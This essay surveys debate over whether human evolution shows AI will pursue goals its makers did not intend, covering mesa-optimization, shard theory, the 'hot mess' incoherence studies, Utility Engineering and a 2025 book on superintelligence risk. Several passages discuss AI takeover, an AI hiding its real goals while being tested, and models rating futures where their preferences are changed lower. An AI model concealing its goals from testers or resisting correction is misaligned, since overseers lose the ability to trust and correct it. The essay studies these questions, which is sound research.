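Cannell would also expect to find the remains of other intelligent species if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, such as the ruins of cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. A commenter suggested that there may be no such ruins because intelligent species are very rare, or because the first one usually becomes non-biological before a second can appear. Only one species on Earth is known to have built cities, so the lack of ruins is almost no evidence about how often such species fail. Cannell notes that people wouldn't be here to ask the question if their own ancestors had failed.

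In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023 with a pseudonymous critic called TekhneMakre, Cannell put the argument in symbols. Let *W* be the state of the world, *B* what human brains aim for, and *E* evolutionary fitness. Then

*W*(now) = opt(*W*(then), *B*)

*E*(*W*(now)) = large

The first line means that people have spent roughly the last 10,000 years reshaping the world to suit *B*. The second means that the resulting world scores highly on *E*. Cannell concludes that any difference between *B* and *E* had little net effect.

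This doesn't follow if people's abilities grew much faster than their numbers. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people, and 100 live there. New tools raise the limit to 10,000, but the inhabitants use most of the gain for comfort, and the population levels off at 1,000. The population has grown tenfold, but it has fallen from 100% to 10% of what the valley could support.

### Total numbers and relative frequency

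TekhneMakre first objected that Cannell had counted the wrong thing. Natural selection spreads genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the population. TekhneMakre imagined two genes that affect share and population size in opposite directions. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B slightly harms its carriers but helps the species as a whole.

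As a made-up example, suppose an organism with neither gene leaves one surviving offspring on average. Gene A gives its carriers 5% more offspring but lowers everyone's number of offspring by up to 20%, in proportion to how common the gene is. Gene B gives its carriers 5% fewer offspring but raises everyone's number by up to 20%.

| How common the gene is | Carrier of A | Non-carrier of A | Carrier of B | Non-carrier of B |
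|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Half the species | 0.945 | 0.90 | 1.045 | 1.10 |
| Nearly universal | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Carriers of A always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so A takes over, even though a species made up of carriers shrinks by 16% per generation. A species made up of carriers of B would grow by 14%, but within a mixed population they always fall behind, so B disappears. The effect on the whole species makes no difference to the outcome because it multiplies everyone's offspring equally. If *p* is A's share of the population, its share one generation later is

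*p*′ = 1.05*p*(1 − 0.2*p*) / [(1 + 0.05*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*)] = 1.05*p* / (1 + 0.05*p*)

and the harm has cancelled out.

A commenter found it odd to measure a gene's success by the share of a population that carries it, since a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. But selection cannot avoid such results. Trees, for example, can shade one another until they all bear less fruit.

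Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger units. A species consists of partly separate local groups, and a group weakened by a harmful gene may lose out to its neighbors. B could also spread if it mainly benefited relatives, who are likely to carry it, as Hamilton's rule predicts. TekhneMakre replied that competition between species and other large groups contributed very little to the selection that shaped humans. Most biologists would probably agree, so the size of the human population is poor evidence of what selection favored in human ancestors.

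Relative gene frequency can't show whether humans as a species have succeeded or failed, because human genes always make up 100% of the human gene pool. It can only rank alleles or people against one another. Cannell considered this a quibble, because humans do well on any reasonable measure that applies to a species. TekhneMakre replied that anyone can make a search look successful by waiting for an extreme result and then claiming it was the goal all along.

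### People who could have had more children

TekhneMakre saw the evidence of failure in individuals, who often know they could have more children and choose not to. Cannell replied that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and that selection works by trying many variants and discarding most of them. TekhneMakre then asked whether an individual would have reproduced more if it had been trying to. Many people obviously would have, unlike a young salmon caught by a heron.

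Someone's genes fail to spread whether they die young or decide against children, so Cannell thinks the difference doesn't matter. But the second premise of the evolution argument is about what people pursue, and a decision not to have children is evidence about that in a way that an early death isn't.

Sperm donation gives an idea of how much reproduction people forgo. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a man who had fathered more than 550 children to stop donating (DW, *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children*, 2023). *We have to stop this man* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes another Dutch donor, aged 43, who has at least 121 children, approaches women mainly online and is still active. Clinical guidelines limit a donor to 25 children in 12 families. Even 25 children is about eleven times the United Nations' world average of 2.25 births per woman, and the donor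 doesn't have to raise any of them.

Cannell sees such men as proof that some people strongly optimize for fitness, for little or no pay, and in some cases by committing felonies that carry long prison sentences. The criminal case TekhneMakre mentions fits this description badly. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients, and DNA tests confirmed that he fathered at least 48 children this way. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that Indiana had no law against this. Cline pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for lying to investigators and received a suspended one-year sentence. Fathering many children also doesn't reveal a donor's motive, which may be to help childless women or to feel important.

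TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific sperm donors and women who freely choose to have a dozen children probably count as pursuing fitness, but considers them very rare. Cannell also named Elon Musk as someone on course for high fitness without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre answered that Musk could have had far more children by donating sperm, which suggests other aims matter more to him.

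Almost any man could have far more children by donating sperm to hundreds of women, partly because so few men do it. Each child has one father, so if every man tried this, the average man would have no more children than before. That limits what humanity could gain from the practice, but it doesn't explain why so few individuals take advantage of it.

TekhneMakre also doubts that population growth reflects what humans want. Better tools, food and medicine help people achieve almost any aim and also keep more people alive, so the growth could be a by-product of pursuing other aims. To learn what people want for its own sake, TekhneMakre would look at what they do when they no longer need power or resources for something else. Small families in rich countries fit this view, though Kolk's finding that Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes have more children does not.

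Late in the dialogue, TekhneMakre gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, though not for Cannell's reasons. TekhneMakre argued that humans have goals for the distant future, such as a flourishing civilization among the stars, while selection has no preference about any future. The dialogue compares selection to a program that searches for fast computer-chip layouts but has no utility function over the rest of the world. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for X and produces a capable planner that pursues Y.

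Cannell still thought that selection has a utility function, because it pushes populations in a definite direction, toward fitness. TekhneMakre's concession doesn't affect the weak form of the argument, but it removes one reason for alarm, the idea that selection had wishes and humans betrayed them.

### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares tests whether people want fitness by imagining offers that anyone who wanted only fitness would accept. In one, a stranger proposes to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a new module. The module would serve fitness in the same ways, such as by getting the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but it would do so by calculation and with more foresight. Soares would refuse, even though the stranger would also make the person more attractive by exactly enough to compensate if the loss of taste put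 off potential partners.

In the other bargain, the person would die at once, and a being made from the same atoms would spread the person's genes as effectively as those atoms could. A pure fitness maximizer would find this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares adds that he would happily die if the replacement used his atoms to pursue his own considered values, so he objects to the purpose rather than to dying. Many other people would turn down both bargains, and their refusal might show only that they want to stay alive.

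The art example avoids this problem and is good evidence that fitness isn't the only thing people want, but it is weaker evidence about how much they want fitness. A parent could refuse the operation and still put their children ahead of everything else, and Soares agrees that many people care a great deal about having children. He also mentions the counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would already have made any such change.

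Cannell thinks the tests are too strict. In his view, a Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin was explicitly pursuing fitness, as far as anyone could before biologists defined it. TekhneMakre describes revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself. Someone who wants thriving children may well feel the same, which suggests that even devoted parents want something other than the greatest possible spread of their genes.

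### Contraception and the size of families

If children have always been one concern among several, contraception may be less of a break with the past than the standard example suggests. The critic who described the moth breeder argues that people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Cannell dates forerunners of the condom to at least 5,000 years ago. People could also limit their families through infanticide, which requires no technology.

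The critic's evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different cultures treat children. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 38% of the births in one study (54 of 141) ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do because they have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, while farmers' children can start work early.

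The critic infers from this that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other concerns, and that it still works as it always did. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people are returning to the habits of foragers as they grow richer, which would explain why families have become smaller. The critic adds that most people still want children. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people had no children and did not want any.

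As another commenter objected, infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Infanticide can also serve fitness, since parents who abandon a newborn when food is short may save their older children from starvation. That reason rarely applies to couples in rich countries who stop at one child.

Foragers who limited their families still left enough survivors to keep the species going for hundreds of thousands of years. Many modern populations are no longer replacing themselves. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that the United Nations figure for global fertility has fallen from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, and that by 2024 fertility was below 2.1, roughly the replacement level, in countries with 68% of the world's people.

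The critic may well be right that people weigh children against other things much as their ancestors did. But if that weighing used to maintain a population and now shrinks it, the same motives have a different effect on reproduction, which is enough for the evolution argument. The history of infanticide does refute the simpler story that a desire for sex produced all the children until contraceptives arrived.

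### What would count as success

Much of the disagreement comes from judging humans by different yardsticks, and each implies a different standard for AI.

| Yardstick | Success for humans | Verdict so far | Success for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past score | The species survives and multiplies | Clear success | Its makers survive and end up better off |
| Available opportunity | People leave about as many descendants as they could | Clear failure | It uses most of its abilities for what its makers want |
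| Expected future | Human genes keep spreading as human powers grow | Unknown | It still serves its makers once it can do without them |

One commenter guessed that even if people make advanced AI safe, the future will contain only about 1% of what evolution would "value" if it could value anything, and called that a failure. Cannell called it a success, arguing that nobody thinks the richest person in the world has failed at getting rich because they have about $100 billion when the maximum possible might be $100 trillion. He also pointed out that MIRI predicts that AI will kill everyone, not that it will deny people most of the best possible future.

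Cannell's measure is therefore the fairer one for judging MIRI's forecast of extinction. But whether 1% is enough depends on what happens to the other 99%. People who spend their money on travel instead of a third child don't endanger the two they have. An AI that used 99% of the Earth's land and energy for its own purposes might leave its makers unable to live on the rest.

Judging humans by their expected future depends on forecasts, which disagree. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports an estimate by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick that global fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026 and that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Under either forecast, humans would vastly outnumber the other apes for a long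 time.

Selection may also push birth rates back up. If 1% of people belonged to a group that had twice as many children as everyone else, and all their descendants stayed and kept the group's habits, the group would be a majority after seven generations, or about two centuries. But some children leave such groups, and technology could change human reproduction faster than selection does. TekhneMakre and several commenters expect people to give up DNA altogether if they can, perhaps by moving their minds into computers.

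Cannell does not count the prediction that humans will eventually fail to serve fitness against his case. Nobody has observed such a failure, and he thinks it circular to predict it and then use the prediction as evidence that AI will fail humans. But he agreed with a commenter that if researchers looked inside an AI and saw it planning to kill them, that would be evidence even before it acted. By the same standard, people's stated wish to leave their biology behind is evidence about their present motives, though it is weak evidence about humanity as a whole because most of the people cited work on AI or write about it.

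It isn't clear how well such a future would serve fitness. A commenter noted that the history of life so far is consistent with selection for copies of DNA molecules, for copies that include accurate simulations, and for copies in any material that does the same job. A world of uploaded minds might score highly on one of these criteria and zero on another. An AI's good record can also fit more than one goal, as with the maze agent and the red doors.

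Even if humans have served fitness well, that result may apply only to a world with many AIs. Cannell attributes humans' success partly to their large numbers, because individual oddities tend to cancel out. He compares a single AI suddenly taking over the world to one medieval person doing so by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the world would still score reasonably well on fitness afterward, and he considers the remaining risk of failure high. He thinks such a takeover is unlikely.

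How much safety numbers provide depends on whether individuals go wrong in the same way. Suppose that each of *n* individuals departs from the intended goal by an amount with variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average departure is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*]

If ρ is zero, a million individuals reduce the variance to a millionth of σ², but if ρ is 0.5, no number of individuals can reduce it below half of σ². Copies of one AI model share the same weights, and different models often share training data and methods, so their errors may be much more alike than Cannell's comparison assumes. Human populations can also shift in the same direction. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), the world's average birth rate has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, a change that averaging over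 billions of people did not remove.

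## Whether humans optimize anything coherently

Birth rates measure how well people have served fitness, but not whether people have steady goals of their own. The second premise of the evolution argument is that people do have such goals, and that the goals are something other than fitness. Yet someone who starts a diet on Monday, eats a whole cake on Tuesday and joins a gym on Wednesday doesn't seem to be pursuing any one goal.

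A critic can object that a person is a bundle of habits and competing drives, with no mesa-objective to compare with inclusive fitness. If so, humans would be poor examples of mesa-optimizers, aligned or misaligned, because Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches using an explicit objective. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) comes close to this view. He calls people "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior", and says that most work on AI risk assumes a very intelligent machine would relentlessly pursue one well-defined goal, although humans, the most intelligent creatures known, do not.

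The objection weakens the strong form of the argument more than the weak form. A bundle of drives can stop serving fitness once contraception is available, just as a single goal can. But a forecast that AI will reshape the world for some unintended purpose depends on the AI keeping that purpose long enough to carry it out.

### Rival accounts of the same behavior

It is hard to tell from outside whether someone has a steady goal, because pursuing one goal badly can look the same as pursuing another goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each act in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is everything the person would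 do in every situation, a pair fits the behavior when

*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose a couple tries for a baby while they have fewer than two children and uses contraception once they have two. At least four accounts fit this behavior. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the reward for trying for a baby and the second is the reward for avoiding pregnancy.

| What the couple wants | Fewer than two children | Two children | How they choose |
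|---|---|---|---|
| Two children | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Take the higher number |
| As many children as possible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Take the higher number at first, then mistakenly take the lower |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follow a fixed habit |
| The opposite of what they do | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always take the lower number |

Watching the couple for longer wouldn't reveal their goal, although one blue door was enough to tell two goals apart in the maze with red doors. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity still remains. This is because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior.

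The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every account that fits has to contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π itself. The last two accounts in the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing an account also adds little complexity. If *p* and *R* fit, then so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* is a planner that treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards.

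The account that most people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of human planning would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use such examples to support this claim, which they present as a conjecture.

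The choice between accounts matters in practice because an AI that believed the second one might try to help the couple by sabotaging their contraception. People rarely make such mistakes about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as an error. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

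Contraceptive use alone therefore can't prove that people don't want to maximize their fitness. That conclusion also requires assuming that adults who understand reproduction, and who say they are happy with two children, aren't making the same mistake for twenty years. This is a safe assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar one when they say it is "certainly not the case" that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

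The result also weakens the incoherence objection. If erratic behavior is compatible with a steady goal and bad planning, the dieter's week doesn't show that she has no goal. Evidence from inside the brain might narrow the possibilities, but someone would still have to decide which parts of the brain count as goals and which as planning.

### Values as many influences

In 2022, Pope and Turner proposed shard theory as another way to describe people. A shard is an influence on decisions that is learned from similar past rewards and becomes active in certain situations. When the sugar in juice rewards a toddler, the brain may at first strengthen only reaching for a cup the child can see. As the child learns more about the world, the same influence comes to favor plans such as walking to the kitchen or asking a parent. Other rewards produce shards for company, play or approval, and the child's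 behavior depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

A simple formula, which is only an illustration of the theory, shows how this could produce the dieter's week:

support for an act = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *b* is how much a shard favors the act, and *w* is how active the shard is in the current situation. Suppose a dieter's liking for cake favors eating it by 1 and her concern for health opposes it by 1. At home, the weights are 1 for cake and 3 for health, so the total is −2 and she plans to eat no cake. Outside a bakery, the weights are 4 and 3, so the total is +1 and she buys cake. The totals give her a consistent ranking of her options in each place, but the ranking differs between the two places.

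Shard theory would similarly explain why someone might ruin an expensive suit to rescue a drowning child but not donate the price of the suit to save a child abroad. Seeing the drowning child activates a concern that reading about a child abroad may not.

Shard theory assumes that the genome specifies little of the brain's higher circuitry in detail, and that the brain acquires values mainly through reward and by learning to predict what it will sense. If genes build in more specific values than the theory assumes, it is incomplete. But it offers an alternative to saying that a person has either one mesa-objective or none. A person planning a holiday searches for options that suit the currently active shards, so the 2019 definition of an optimizer might describe the person during that search even if it doesn't describe their life as a whole.

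### From breathing to the fear of death

The defender of the evolution argument who gave the smallpox example placed drives on a spectrum by how much behavior they fix. Breathing and blinking are at the most fixed end. It is hard to say whether a person has a goal of breathing or just a mechanism that makes it happen regularly, and a cup has the "goal" of holding water in much the same sense. A drive to make art leaves more open, but not much more. People once painted cave walls with ground-up plants, and now they buy acrylics and paint on canvas.

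At the other extreme, people use reasoning to work out how to satisfy abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death. In the ancestral environment, curiosity might have led someone to find out which plants were edible. It has since led people to launch rockets and study abstract mathematics, which natural selection had no opportunity to favor or discourage.

The results can come suddenly, as they did with smallpox. For most of history, nobody understood how diseases worked, and many people thought they were divine punishment or found reasons to accept them. An outside observer would have seen no sign of a drive to eradicate disease. Then, within a few generations, people learned to make vaccines in bulk and set up international organizations to distribute them. The last natural case of smallpox came in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization intensified its campaign.

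The example is a good answer to the incoherence objection. The vaccinators presumably broke their personal resolutions as often as anyone else, but together they pursued one aim for a decade across dozens of countries. People with conflicting drives can therefore carry out a long and effective plan, especially when an organization keeps them to it.

The critic, who thought people in the distant past would have cheered the doctors, expected old drives to stay recognizable even where customs clash. A tribal warrior might be disgusted by office life, but much of his disgust would come from what he had learned about earning respect. If he found he could earn respect and affection in an office, he might come to like it. The two positions are compatible for predicting an AI. A list of everything the AI has done so far may be a poor guide to what it will do with new knowledge, and an accurate list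 of its drives would be a better guide.

The defender suspected that the AI models of the time lacked sufficiently abstract drives, possibly for the same reasons that they weren't very capable. If so, more capable systems might pursue goals more consistently. Three studies provide evidence on whether they do.

### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 acquaintances, all of whom had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed machine learning models, living things, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He asked the coherence group to judge how well each entity's behavior could be explained as pursuing one fixed goal, and how far it avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

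Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that people may find it harder to see the purpose of what intelligent animals do.

Living things also ranked much higher in coherence than AI models of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution preserves extra intelligence only in creatures that use it to increase their fitness. If he is right, humans may be more coherent than an AI of similar ability, which is a reason not to rely on the human example.

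Readers raised other problems in the discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One said the result for institutions could come from which ones people listed. Famous institutions are likely to be intelligent, coherent or both, so famous ones that lack one quality tend to have the other. The same reader pointed out that a thirsty oak tree in a box wouldn't pull a lever for water. People may call an oak coherent because its behavior is simple to describe, even though it is bad at getting what it needs.

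Another reader rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's essay as an amoeba's attempt to reassure other amoebas about humans. Humans are much less consistent than amoebas, but they kill vast numbers of amoebas with bleach, usually without thinking about it. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this by treating effectiveness as roughly total ability multiplied by the share of it that an agent applies coherently. If ability rises from 1 to 10 while the coherent share falls from 90% to 30%, effectiveness still rises from 0.9 to 3.

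### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from that average. The paper defines error incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer to 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent direction.

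The coding tasks show what this measures. Each task comes with automatic tests that the model's program can pass or fail. If a program passes a certain test in a fraction *q* of attempts, then

error = 1 − *q*

bias² = (1 − *q*)²

variance = *q*(1 − *q*)

Dividing the variance by the error gives *q*, so the incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model improves from passing each test half the time to passing each test 90% of the time, its incoherence by this measure rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although it fails only a fifth as often.

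The clearest result is that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, 500 coding tasks, and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less coherent.

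*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long chain of plausible reasoning might justify more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The correlation remains, but it is less certain that long reasoning causes models to lose track of what they are doing.

Model size had a mixed effect on error incoherence. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest fifth or so of questions, their errors tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Gemma3 models followed a similar pattern, but Llama3 models did not on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent" in a summary they later revised.

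They also tried to train a simple mesa-optimizer. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. But every training example led toward the right point, and none included a proxy, like the red door, that always went along with the real target. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a network would choose such a proxy over the target.

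In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A nearly perfect model whose few errors are random would score close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score 0. RobertM adds that an AI hiding its real goals could look friendly but incoherent while researchers were testing it. A commenter points out that good players of some games have to vary their moves at random, so high variance can be a sign of skill.

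Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure is about what errors consist of, not how often they happen. He would prefer an AI with mostly random errors, because its unwanted behavior is less likely to add up to a plan. Another commenter connected the measure to misalignment by arguing that a very capable AI with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would know how to get what it wanted and would keep doing so. Frequent random failures would then be some evidence that an AI isn't both very capable and pursuing the wrong goal. This seems right for an AI that pursues its goal openly, but it doesn't address RobertM's point about an AI that waits.

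### Preferences that form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

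Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

One test of coherence measured how often preferences were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin flip would make a quarter of all sets of three options circular, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences between gambles were closer to those expected from the utilities of the possible prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

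A ranking can be consistent without anyone having intended it. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues say that a model may deny this preference when asked directly. The researchers also scored some outcomes by how much each would help AIs similar to the model spread, multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit, much as Hamilton did. The models' utilities correlated moderately with these scores, even though nobody had selected the models for how many descendants they left.

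The results also contain an inconsistency that the researchers don't treat as one. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. Suppose an agent divides a sum by 1 plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Once that year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again, so an agent can rank its options consistently whenever it is asked and still abandon its own plans.

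The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) combined many answers to find a model's typical preference, while Hägele and colleagues (2026) measured how far single answers strayed from the typical one. In the 2026 study, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every attempt, which would count as near indifference by the 2025 method. The 2025 study asked for one-letter answers, which give a model little room to drift, and the 2026 study found that errors became more variable as the work got longer. The 2026 study also found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions, which agrees with the 2025 result.

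Larger models seem to have more orderly preferences when researchers ask them for quick choices, but it is much less clear whether they pursue those preferences more steadily over a long task. Sohl-Dickstein's survey can't answer that question, because it recorded what people thought of AI models in early 2023.

### Three possibilities for AI

If advanced AI turns out to be incoherent, the main danger is accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Incoherence would make the strong form of the evolution argument less plausible, since no hidden goal would be guiding the damage. It would also give developers more warning, because an AI that behaves erratically probably does so in testing too. But a powerful agent can be deadly without a consistent goal, as the amoebas' situation illustrates.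 Incoherence also doesn't protect against a badly chosen training objective. Hägele and colleagues expect flaws in the objective to account for a larger share of the remaining errors as other kinds of error shrink.

An AI could instead be partly coherent, with many learned values that each influence its plans in some situations. This possibility most resembles humans and the agents that shard theory describes. Its makers would have to worry about a collection of proxies, some close to what they intended and others not. Having several values might make an extreme outcome less likely, since a plan that served one value would often conflict with another. Still, humans, with their mixed motives, eradicated smallpox and have driven many species to extinction. The AI's behavior would depend on which values were active when it made an important decision, and tests in familiar situations might never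 activate those values.

The hardest case to predict is an AI that starts out as a mixture and then makes itself coherent. Sohl-Dickstein raises this as a way his own conclusion could fail, since a sufficiently intelligent agent might notice that it was undermining itself and try to stop. It might not bother if it was already getting most of what it wanted. If it did, its final values could depend on accidents in how it resolved its conflicts. Suppose three equally strong influences rank three plans as follows:

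- *x*, then *y*, then *z*
- *y*, then *z*, then *x*
- *z*, then *x*, then *y*

Two of the three influences favor *x* over *y*, two favor *y* over *z*, and two favor *z* over *x*. If the AI settles each choice by majority and compares *x* with *y* first, *x* wins but then loses to *z*, so the AI ends up with *z*. If it starts with *y* and *z*, it ends up with *x*, and if it starts with *z* and *x*, it ends up with *y*. Someone who knew the three influences exactly would still need to know the order of the comparisons to predict the result.

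Developers might want to intervene once they saw which plan had won, but by then the AI could have a reason to object. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the reversed preference was more important. The researchers found no sign that the models of that time actively resisted being changed.

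## A 2025 book, its critics and the comparison with selective breeding

The dispute over evolution took place mostly on blogs and forums until September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). In the fourth chapter, they rely heavily on evolution to argue that such an AI would not want what its makers intended.

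### Ice cream and sucralose

The chapter includes a dialogue between two aliens watching Earth. Aliens who knew that human ancestors had evolved to seek sugar, salt and fat might predict that people who could make any food they liked would choose bear fat with honey and flakes of salt. People instead eat ice cream, and they prefer it frozen, which is hard to infer from an ancestral diet. Sucralose is even stranger because it is sweet but supplies no energy.

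In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) lists contraception and the peacock's tail among the book's other examples. In his summary, the lesson is that knowing how selection or training produced a mind helps little in predicting what it will want in other conditions.

The 2019 paper used humans mainly to show that an agent's objective can differ from the one that shaped it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that engineers could not predict the difference. They describe three ways an AI could depart from its makers' wishes. Training may reward something other than what the makers think they are asking for, the AI may develop motives that don't match the reward, and it may satisfy those motives in unexpected ways once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the "complications" that can arise with vignettes about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink.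 They add that more complications could appear after training, when an AI reflects on its own preferences or builds other AIs.

One reader informally tested the ice cream example by making the bear fat dish and reported that it was surprisingly good. A commenter argued that if people prefer the dish and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, the example works against the chapter's argument. The aliens' prediction would then fail when people's options are limited and come true when they can have whatever they want, which is the opposite of what the chapter needs. Others replied that factories still make ice cream rather than the bear fat dish, though an alien who knew about farming might have guessed that people would farm dairy cows instead of bears.

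A few portions of bear fat are too little evidence to settle the matter, but the aliens predict a good deal correctly, since ice cream is sweet and fatty. A commenter on Hanson's review defended the book, saying it claims only that the details are unpredictable. How alarming that is depends on whether an AI's makers could tolerate mistakes in the details.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that sucralose brings people closer to what would help them reproduce, because plentiful sugar turned the taste for sweetness into a health problem and sucralose has no calories. Nobody starves or goes childless because of a craving for sucralose. The objection is fair. Sucralose is poor evidence that the taste for sweetness leaves people with fewer descendants, and contraception is a better example of misalignment with natural selection.

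### MacAskill's review

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on Twitter. He takes the danger seriously and has put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, but he rejects the book's near-certainty. He thinks the comparison with evolution is a fine way to explain the gist of AI training to a layperson, and to show that developers don't automatically get what they trained for when conditions change. But he considers it a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

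His most basic objection is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, but developers will be trying to produce AI that behaves well in them. This objection concerns what someone with a goal could do, so it differs from the complaint that evolution has no goals. A designer who wanted humans to stay devoted to reproduction could have given contraceptives to one village of early humans, watched what happened, and changed the design.

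MacAskill lists several other advantages that developers have. They can observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones meant to provoke bad behavior. They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, while natural selection acts only on genomes that vary at random. Interpretability tools show them part of how a network works. They can also train against a general desire to multiply or gain power, which natural selection rewarded very strongly.

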